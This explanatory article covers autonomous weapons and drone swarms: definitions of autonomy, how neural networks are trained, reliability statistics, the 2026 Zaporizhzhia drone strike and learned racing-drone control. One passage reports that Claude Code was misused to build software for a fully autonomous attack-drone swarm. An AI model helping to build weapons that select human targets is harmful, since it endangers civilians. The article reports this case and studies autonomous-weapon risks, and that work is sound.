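# Autonomous weapons and drone swarms: reliability, interpretable control and human oversight

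## Autonomous weapons, drone swarms and learned control

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Both kinds existed decades before the current interest in artificial intelligence, but cheap armed drones have made them a practical matter for ordinary army units. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

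A person still steers most of these drones over a radio link. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its own camera), including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Onboard software needs no link and could let one person direct several aircraft, but someone has to know that it will do what it should. This is unusually hard to establish for the parts of the software that are neural networks, because engineers train them on examples instead of writing the rules they follow.

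### Who selects the target

Most people in the debate use the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in American weapons. It distinguishes the categories by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so if an operator sends a weapon after any tank of a given model, the weapon is selecting the target.

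Commentators more often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody approves targets or stops attacks once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, in that order. The match is slightly inexact because the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Its reasoning is that a person who can halt an attack has not necessarily chosen the target. The loop is also not the Pentagon's own term. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons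 Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in US policy.

An engineer often cannot determine a weapon's category by taking it apart. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses this case to argue that autonomy depends on the choice to let a machine act as well as on its ability to do so. The United States also classes some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's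 view.

States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but a United Nations expert group settled on a "working characterization" in September 2026. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The word "identify" was contentious, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. If a weapon must do all three tasks alone to qualify, a state can argue that a weapon is not covered because a person identified the target.

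According to an unofficial machine transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the final version. On that reading, the Altius would probably qualify no matter how its owner operates it, while under the American definitions the same drone with the same operator is semi-autonomous. The two texts agree about groups of targets, since the chair also distinguished a particular formation that people have identified from a class of objects from which the machine picks.

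Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They cite the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, both in service since the 1980s, which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Just Security adds the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s. Engineers can describe a radar's signal in advance, so a weapon like the Harpy can be fully autonomous without any learned component, while a drone with a neural network on board can be semi-autonomous. How autonomous a weapon is and how its makers produced its software are therefore separate questions, and answering the second requires a closer look at the weapon.

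### One drone, function by function

Consider a small four-rotor drone that searches a road for trucks. Its software runs through the same chain of functions many times a second.

The chain begins with sensing. A camera produces images, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, and a satellite receiver supplies position. Conventional code turns these signals into numbers.

Next the drone needs an estimate of its own position, speed and tilt. Engineers usually write this software by hand, and the standard method is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement. Suppose the program predicts from the last known speed that the drone has flown 100 metres along the road, and the satellite receiver gives 104. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards 104, and moves it further if the receiver is usually more accurate. With a weighting of one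 quarter, the new estimate is 101 metres, which anyone who knows the formula can check. Where satellite signals fail, software can estimate movement from camera images, and some of that software is learned.

Object recognition is the function that is now almost entirely learned through training. A neural network takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that about 87 percent of the objects labelled "truck" with a score of about 0.87 are trucks.

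Most drones then choose an action by following written rules, such as following the road, turning back when the battery runs low, or showing the operator any truck that scores above 0.8. A human in the loop would sit at this stage, between recognition and action. Anyone can read the short line of code for the truck rule, but the word "truck" in it refers to the output of a network, which can't be read in the same way.

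In the last step, a program controls the motors. Hundreds of times a second, it compares the drone's intended tilt with its actual tilt and speeds up or slows down each rotor roughly in proportion to the difference. Engineers normally write this program by hand too. In experiments, researchers have trained neural networks to do this step, and a few have trained a single network to do several steps at once.

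A typical drone of this kind has a learned part between programmed parts. Bondar and Mande write that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. They define a fully autonomous drone as one that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of attack. They say that no one has fielded such a drone, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Later in the same paper, however, they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which suggests that the term does not have a fixed meaning. None of these drones has a chatbot on board. Horowitz and Kahn note that AI running on a weapon has to be narrow, and that it is not yet clear what a large language model would add beyond the need for much more testing.

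### What training does, and why the weights do not reveal the rule

A programmed controller follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "if the height is below ten metres, climb". A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that has been trained to turn sensor readings into actions.

A neural network is a long calculation built from small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. To train one to recognise trucks, engineers collect thousands of images with correct labels and start with random weights. They run an image through the network and compute a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is far from the label. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the amount by which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program shifts each weight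 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The procedure repeats this many times over all the images and keeps whatever weights make the loss small. No one enters a description of a truck at any point during training.

A single unit is easy to understand. With inputs *a* and *b* and weights 2 and −1, a common type of unit outputs 2*a* − *b* when that is positive and zero otherwise. But even a small image-recognition network has millions of weights, and most units take their inputs from other units. Usually no single weight stands for "wheel". The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and an engineer could reorder the units within a layer to get a different list of numbers that computes exactly the same thing. Anyone who has the file can calculate the network's output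 for any image, but they don't have a shorter description of the network to compare with what they wanted.

That gap matters because different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose that in every training image with a truck, the truck stands on a paved road. Weights that respond to the paving will lower the loss about as well as weights that respond to the truck, and the network will pass a test on more images from the same collection. But when the drone flies over a farm, it misses the truck in the field and marks an empty stretch of road. This difference between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. Programmed rules also fail in new conditions, but their assumptions are written down, so a reader can see that the height rule relies on the height sensor.

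### Swarms and mere numbers

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each aircraft. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count, but drones that fly separate preset routes are not a swarm, however many are launched. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb struck airfields deep inside Russia with many small quadcopters in June 2025. In Just Security's account, operators picked the final targets on their screens and each drone could correct its own path after losing the signal, which describes a mass launch rather than a swarm.

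A simple way to test whether drones are coordinating is to remove one and see whether the others spread out to cover the gap or take over its task. If they carry on as before, they were only flying at the same time. A central computer can coordinate the drones by giving each one its orders, or each drone can adjust to messages from its neighbours. Anduril advertises similar teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator".

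Coordination makes the software harder to evaluate, because one drone's output becomes another's input. A wrong report from one aircraft can redirect several, and tests of a single drone will not show this. Coordination also makes definitions of autonomous weapons harder to apply. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, spotted from the air twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person selected the formation, but if the drones now search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it, the recognition software determines which tanks those are. It is doubtful that the original selection still covers them.

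Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover the software that directs a force from the ground, as well as the drones. If such a program matched targets to drones with no person involved, each drone would only be obeying an order, and an inspector who looked only at the drones would find nothing autonomous about them. The wording of the American definition allows this broader reading because it depends on whether an operator intervenes, and the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

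### Reliability and the rule of three

Reliability is the probability that a system behaves correctly within its operating envelope, the stated conditions (place, weather, targets, duration) in which it is meant to work and has been tested. A reliability figure means very little without its envelope, because "99 percent reliable" might describe only clear days over open country.

Someone also has to define correct behaviour. The Pentagon defines failure broadly, to include jamming, decoys, operator error and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as faulty code. It separately defines an unintended engagement, roughly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. A drone that never fires has no unintended engagements but is useless as a weapon, and the Pentagon states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging. Testers therefore have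 at least two error rates to measure, and lowering one, for instance by raising the score that the recognition network must reach, will often raise the other.

How much testing does a given claim need? Suppose a drone completes *n* test flights without a failure, and call its true probability of failure on each flight *p*. If the flights are independent, the chance of getting through all of them cleanly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that such a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

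(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Hence *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* trials with no failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Three hundred flights without a failure support a claim of "under 1 percent", and 3,000 support "under 0.1 percent". Showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many flights. Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or higher, 300 flights would all succeed at most about one time in twenty. One failure in 300 flights raises the upper limit to about 1.6 percent, and getting it back under 1 percent takes about 470 flights in total, with no further failures.

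These numbers, though large for a test programme, are small compared with those in a war. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. Most have human pilots, but a learned controller that failed on 0.1 percent of missions would fail about 100 times in 100,000 missions.

The derivation also rests on assumptions that are easy to break. The flights have to be independent, and 300 flights over the same field on the same afternoon are closer to one trial repeated. They have to resemble the conditions of use, so 300 summer flights without a failure do not support any estimate of the failure rate in snow. The controller also has to stay the same. Retraining changes its weights, so under the rule the old version's flights do not count toward the new version's total. Unlike makers of car brakes, drone makers also have to consider an opponent. An opponent who finds a condition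 in which the drone fails will try to bring it about, and the failure rate from the test range is then no longer a good guide.

### Reliable, predictable, interpretable, verified

Since testing is expensive, people look for other grounds for trust, and they tend to confuse several terms when describing them. The choice of terms has also been a diplomatic issue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the expert group's final text no longer included references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

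A system is *predictable* if a person who knows the situation can say beforehand what it will do. A predictable system may still do the wrong thing every time. An anti-personnel mine "explodes when someone steps on it", as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). That is easy to foresee, but if correct behaviour means harming soldiers and sparing civilians, the mine is very unreliable, because it responds only to weight. A system can also be reliable but unpredictable. A delivery drone that picks its route at random may arrive 999 times in 1,000, even though nobody can say beforehand which streets it will fly over.

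An *interpretable* controller is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how its inputs lead to its actions. A recognition network can be reliable without being interpretable. It can label nearly every truck correctly across its whole operating envelope even if its engineers cannot state the rule it applies. An interpretable controller can also be hard to predict. For example, fifty drones might each keep five metres from the nearest neighbour and otherwise steer the way their neighbours are steering. Both rules are easy to understand, but where the group will be in ten minutes may depend on gusts of wind and small differences in starting position that no one has measured.

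In the strict sense, a *verified* system has been formally verified, meaning that someone has proved mathematically that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs. The proof can work directly on a network's weights, so nobody has to understand the network. But it covers only the stated property. An engineer might prove that a controller never commands a bank steeper than 30 degrees, whatever the sensors report, and the drone could still fly level into a hillside. Proving the property that matters most in a weapon, that it attacks only what it should, would require an exact statement of which images show a legitimate target. Engineers train recognition networks because nobody knows how to write that statement.

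## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026: a drone that chose its own target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later Andrew Kramer reported in the *New York Times* that the drone had no pilot and that software on board had picked what to hit (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

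The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft that resembles a model aeroplane. Before launch, operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. It carried stored images of the terrain so that it could follow landmarks on the way. According to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts whom Kramer interviewed, it chose its exact target itself when it was near the station. The target was most likely the propane tanks, because the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack such tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

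The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a flight failure, and the recognition software may have worked as intended. The reports do not explain the collision. The drone may have been unable to sense obstacles, or it may have misjudged its height, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. A more reliable drone would not necessarily have spared civilians, because reliability does not protect them if the operators are willing to kill them. If this drone had flown correctly, it would have struck propane tanks at a civilian gas station. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia on gas station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, and that the reason for choosing these targets is unclear.

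Whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to aim, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definitions. If the target was a tank, the software selected it. The second reading fits the reports better, since nobody describes an operator marking a particular tank, and the drone was apparently looking for any tank. The drone was still not "fully autonomous" as Bondar and Mande define the term, because people had programmed its course, though most newspapers called it that.

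Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the strike. Without a Russian account, outsiders do not know what conditions the makers designed the drone for or what tests its software had passed before the drone flew over a city.

### The evidence for autonomy

Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected that the drones were autonomous because the wrecks contained small Nvidia computers and no antennas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, reports that the drones also carried video cameras, and that the one in the fatal strike was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal. It also reports that investigators read the computer's unencrypted memory and found the terrain images and code showing which types of target the drone could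 recognise and attack.

Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. The missing antenna and radio silence show that no pilot was steering the drone by radio. But a drone flying to preset coordinates would also be silent, as would one steered through a fibre-optic cable, although the cable should then be in the wreckage. The camera and computer make simple preset flight less likely, but the drone could have used them only to navigate, by comparing the ground below with the stored images. The findings so far would all fit a drone that finds its own way to a spot a person chose.

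Only the code suggests that the drone chose its own target. In Kramer's report, Bondar calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI, but the module is weak evidence by itself. It is a Jetson Orin, which Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile. Nvidia, which is not a party to the war, confirmed the model from the *Times*'s photographs, but the only account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

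There is also some doubt about which drone's computer the experts read. The drone that killed the three people exploded, and Meduza points out that its wreck does not appear in the *Times* article. The officials showed reporters debris from two other drones that had not detonated. Kramer writes that the unencrypted chip was the one "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", while Tom's Hardware refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The readable computer could have come from another drone in the group. It probably ran the same program as the one that killed, but Russia was still testing these drones, and developers often change software between test flights. Kramer's use of "most likely" about the propane tanks suggests that the experts inferred the target from the list of classes and had no record of the drone's last seconds.

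Other finds make the Ukrainian account more plausible. Investigators had recovered Molniyas of this type before July, including one described in TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, which struck a Ukrainian facility and contained only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. A year earlier, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), Ukrainian intelligence had reported that the V2U, another Russian drone, was using the same type of Nvidia computer to search for and select targets in the Sumy region. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, drew the same conclusion about the V2U, partly from its behaviour on the battlefield. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a reason for caution because Ukraine is at war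 with Russia, though nobody could have collected the wrecks anywhere else.

Retellings have already changed some details. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), the drone "independently" selected and struck a gas station. By Kramer's account, people selected the gas station and the drone struck a wall.

### What a wreck can reveal

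Suppose investigators have a working computer from such a drone and can read everything on it. They can work out the planned route by matching the stored terrain images to a map. They can also read the ordinary code, which may contain the list of target classes, the score an object must reach before the drone attacks, and the instructions for what to do if the drone finds no target.

Investigators may also have the network's weights, which would let them test it on thousands of photographs of gas stations, at dusk, in rain or with people standing by the pumps, and count its mistakes without flying a drone. The rule of three applies to these tests as well as to flights, and testing on photographs costs far less. An investigator with the file could in principle learn more about the network's error rates than a maker who tests mainly in combat. Bondar found that Russia tends to scale up drone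 projects, including the Molniya, only after they have proved themselves on the battlefield. Combat can show whether a drone hits things often enough to be worth buying, but false alarms are hard to count there.

The code cannot show why the network responded to a given image. Class labels are words typed by a programmer, so if the list contains "propane tank", investigators know what the makers wanted the network to respond to, but still have to find out what it actually responds to. To explain the strike itself, they would also need the frames the camera took on 6 July, which an explosion tends to destroy.

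If a frame survived, running it through the network might give a box around a white cylinder and the output "propane tank, 0.91". That would establish what the drone was aiming at, but not why the score was so high. The score could have come from the cylinder's shape, or from the canopy and pumps beside it, if tanks and canopies usually appeared together in training. An investigator could paint out the canopy, run the altered picture and see whether the score drops. This is a crude post-hoc explanation, and more refined methods have their own problems.

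A drone's wreckage is also unlikely to contain its training images. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If that is right, the network learned from computer-generated scenes, and its makers took the risk that real tanks, with their rust and glare, would look too different for it to recognize.

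Investigators also see a skewed sample. A drone that works destroys its own computer, so the best specimens come from drones whose warheads failed. Investigators can use wrecks to learn what a type of drone contains, but not to calculate its success rate.

### The Bakhmut test and the more common practice

Zaporizhzhia may not have been the first place where a drone killed people it had selected. In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed an earlier case. According to the retelling in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, also mentions a truck. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), by the German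 broadcaster ntv, rightly treats the story as the manufacturer's assertion, since the company was describing its own product two years after the event. *Line Crossed?* says the case would, "if true", be the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing on its own decision.

The two cases also require different things of the software. A drone sent to destroy everything in an area hardly needs to recognise objects. If only enemy soldiers are there, nearly any object it finds is a valid target, but if a medic or a villager is there, the software will not prevent an attack on them. The whole judgement lies with the person who chose the area and the hour. The Zaporizhzhia drone had to find one kind of object among many others in a city, which is a much harder task for a network.

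Both countries are still experimenting with drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine has tested them in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

Most machine vision in the war is used only after a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot flies the drone by remote control, finds the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone through what soldiers call the "last mile". The attack can continue if the link to the pilot fails at this stage. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises an earlier *Times* report, says that both armies were fielding such drones by January. Under the American directive, they are semi-autonomous.

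Tracking a target is also a different calculation from recognising one. A tracking program can take the patch of the image that the pilot marked and look for the most similar patch in the next frame, many times a second, without being able to recognise a truck. It typically fails by switching to something else when smoke or a passing vehicle briefly hides the target. That error can kill the wrong people, but it starts from an object that a person has looked at, and the pilot has a few seconds to notice it if the link still works.

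The skills needed to go further are spreading. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months, including, for the first time, some that involved software for conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six weapons cases, two of them in Russia. In one, Russian freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the group wanted the swarm to be fully autonomous. The trade site DroneXL reports that the software was meant to pick targets, including people, with no human veto.

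The language model in this case was a programming tool and would not have run on the drones. It can shorten the time a team spends writing software. It helps much less with the slower work of test-flying the drones often enough, and in varied enough conditions, to know their error rate. Freelancers have no test range or review board, so easier programming is likely to produce more weapons whose reliability nobody has measured.

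### How recognition fails

The simplest failure is misclassification, such as when the network labels a water tank or a parked road tanker as a "propane tank". Testers can count such errors if they have enough labelled pictures, and more training usually reduces them.

A network can also classify an object correctly and still send the drone to the wrong target. The propane tank may belong to a hospital kitchen, or the military truck may be carrying wounded soldiers. Attacking either would be a grave mistake, but an accuracy test would count the network's output as correct. Better recognition of trucks would not prevent the mistake, because whether an attack is permissible depends on facts that the label leaves out, and often on facts that no camera can see.

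Changed conditions are the distribution shift described earlier, for example when snow covers the tank, the sun is low, or a new batch of drones has a different lens. The network still outputs a label and a score, which may be high, and usually gives no warning that anything is unusual.

An opponent can also cause errors by arranging the scene to deceive the drone. Armies have used dummy vehicles for generations, and a good dummy fools people as well as software. Researchers have also shown that some patterns mislead a network while a person would see nothing wrong. Unlike changes in the weather, an opponent can deliberately exploit a network's weak spots, and can look for them in a recovered computer if its contents are readable. If every drone in a group carries the same weights, a trick that works on one works on all of them.

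Some experts in Kramer's report nonetheless argue that armies should be required to put AI in weapons, because a drone with a camera can examine what it is about to hit and a shell cannot. The argument is serious, but it applies only to software that can call off an attack. The code from Zaporizhzhia, as the officials described it, listed things to attack. To be safer than a shell, a drone also needs to recognise things that should stop an attack, such as a person standing beside a tank, and to do so more reliably than it recognises the tank.

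### Rare targets and false alarms

Published scores for detectors that work on drone pictures are lower than a newcomer might expect. Researchers usually report average precision, a score between 0 and 100 percent that falls both when a detector misses objects and when it draws boxes where there are none, so it is not the share of objects found. VisDrone is a public collection of drone pictures that Chinese researchers took, mostly over cities. The largest version of UAV-DETR, a detector that Huaxiang Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, scores about 51 percent on it, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the object by roughly half. Many of the people and vehicles in these pictures are only a few pixels across, and the score averages over ten classes, so a detector for one kind of large tank should do better.

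Even a far better detector can flag more false targets than valid ones when valid targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 10 are valid targets. Its detector flags 95 percent of the valid targets and only 1 percent of the other objects.

True detections: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

False detections: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

Share of detections that are correct: 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9 percent

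The detector produces about 10 true detections and 100 false ones. Neither error rate is bad in itself, but false detections outnumber true ones because there are 999 ordinary objects for every target, a proportion that statisticians call the base rate. The problem is worse for a drone that can attack only once. If 100 such drones each dive at the first object they flag, and objects come into view in random order, about 91 will hit something that is not a valid target.

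The obvious remedy is a much lower false-alarm rate. The detector can flag only about one in 1,000 ordinary objects if half of its detections are to be correct, and only about one in 20,000 if 95 percent are to be correct. To support the lower rate by the rule of three, testers would have to run the detector on 60,000 ordinary objects without a false alarm, and those objects would have to be as varied as the ones in the place of use.

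Benchmark scores don't show this problem because researchers fill benchmark pictures with the objects they want to detect. With the same two error rates, a network draws mostly correct boxes over a busy car park but mostly false ones over open country with a few vehicles.

Searching a smaller area helps much more. If a gas station contains 50 objects, and 4 of them are the tanks that the operators want to hit, the same detector would average 3.8 true detections and about 0.5 false ones, so nearly nine in ten would be correct. This may be why the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case set a particular gas station as the destination and left only the final choice of target to the software. A person who approves each target can also reject false detections, if the picture is clear and there is time to look at it. But the smaller search area improves the odds only if the drone is actually over it.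 A navigation error of three streets might put the drone over an area with no propane tanks, where every detection would be false.

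## Racing drones: what learned flight control can do and where it fails

A drone that recognises the right object still has to fly to it, and the one in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on the way. The best measurements of how well neural networks fly drones come from civilian drone racing. Human racers wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and steer quadcopters through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Autonomous drones fly the same kind of course without a pilot. Every run ends in a finishing time or a crash, so the results are hard to dispute.

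Early autonomous racing drones were slow. The winner of a 2016 contest passed 10 of 26 gates in 1 minute 26 seconds, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). In 2019 a professional pilot flew the course of a million-dollar contest in 6 seconds. The two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023). *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, the paper that reports this, describes Swift, a University of Zurich drone that later beat human champions.

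### Training by reward

Engineers train flight controllers with deep reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers can't train the controller on labeled examples, as they would a recognition network, because nobody can label thousands of situations with the correct motor commands.

Nearly all of this training happens in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The simulator uses the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotor speeds, together with the network's commands, to calculate where the drone will be a hundredth of a second later. The network then receives the drone's new state and issues new commands. Swift's controller takes in 31 numbers, which describe the drone's motion, its last command and the corners of the next gate. It outputs four numbers: the total thrust and the rate of turn about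 each of three axes. The controller has two layers of 128 units, which makes it tiny compared with an image-recognition network.

After each step, a formula gives the network a score, called the reward. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, used a simple one at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands:

reward = metres gained towards the next gate − 0.001 × rate of rotation

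A collision scores −10 and ends the run. The drone scores one point per metre of progress, or about 0.2 per step when flying straight at a gate at 20 metres per second, so a crash loses it the equivalent of ten metres plus everything it would have scored afterwards. Suppose a tighter turn gains one extra metre by the end of the run but carries a 1 percent risk of a crash with 60 metres still to fly. The expected loss is 0.01 × (10 + 60) = 0.7, less than the gain of 1, so training favours the tighter turn, and a racing drone that occasionally clips a gate may be doing what it was rewarded for.

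During training, a second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward should still follow from each situation. The training program then adjusts the controller's weights to make the actions in a simulated flight more likely if the flight earned more than the critic estimated, and less likely if it earned less. The critic is used only in training and does not go on the drone. Both the Zurich and Delft groups used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the controller's behaviour, since a big change based on a few lucky flights could ruin it. Ferede and colleagues ran 100 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of simulated flying. Swift's training had the same number of steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

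### From the simulator to the aircraft

No simulator matches a real drone exactly. Battery voltage sags, propellers differ slightly and airflow is complex at high speed. Moving a controller from simulation to reality is therefore itself a distribution shift. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly changes the simulated physics before each run so that the network has to work on many slightly different drones.

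Ferede and colleagues trained separate controllers with each physical constant randomly varied by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. Each controller then made three 12-second flights on a real drone with 3-inch propellers, and the team repeated the flights in simulation.

| Random variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed on the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
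| Up to 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 |
| Up to 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 |
| Up to 30% | 41 | 37 |

Of the four controllers, the one trained without variation earned the highest reward in simulation but was the only one that failed on the real drone, so a developer choosing by simulated reward would have picked it. Too much variation makes the controller fly more slowly, because it has to suit even the weakest drone it trained on.

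Randomisation helps only within the range it covers. In simulation, the Delft team's controllers tuned for the 3-inch drone crashed in at least 99.8 percent of runs on a model with 5-inch propellers, and those tuned for the larger drone crashed in every run on the smaller one. A general controller, trained on a range that included both, flew both real drones but was slower than the controllers tuned for each.

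To train Swift, Kaufmann and colleagues instead flew the real drone for about 50 seconds in a hall where cameras tracked its exact position. They measured how its motion and its own position estimates differed from the simulator's, then added those differences to the simulator for another round of training. In a simulated comparison, a controller trained with randomisation could not finish a lap once the physics or the sensor noise became realistic, while Swift could. The team acknowledged that the comparison favoured Swift, because the other controllers lacked its real flight data. When given the team's noise measurements, those controllers improved but still did not finish reliably. The drawback of Swift's method is that the corrections are specific to one drone, one track and one hall.

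The reward used in training also affects how well a controller transfers from simulation to real drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), controllers rewarded only for winning races transferred more reliably than controllers rewarded for progress towards gates, when both were trained with the same simulator and randomisation.

### Swift against three champions

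The Zurich team held its races in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The 75-metre track had seven gates. Three human champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, had a week to practise on it and then raced Swift one at a time over three laps.

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds against Vanover's best of 17.96. It also had a structural advantage because it reacted in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots need about 220. Eight of its ten losses followed collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. In the other two, the human pilot flew faster.

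Kaufmann and colleagues attribute some of the risk to Swift having no information about its opponent and aiming for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead. They could also hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had never been trained to recover from a crash. Swift's vision system also relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail.

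### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

Swift had raced in its makers' own hall, but in April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) supplied the drones, built the track and banned external position-tracking systems. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors. Teams did have training data and track maps in advance, according to a rival team's page, MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*.

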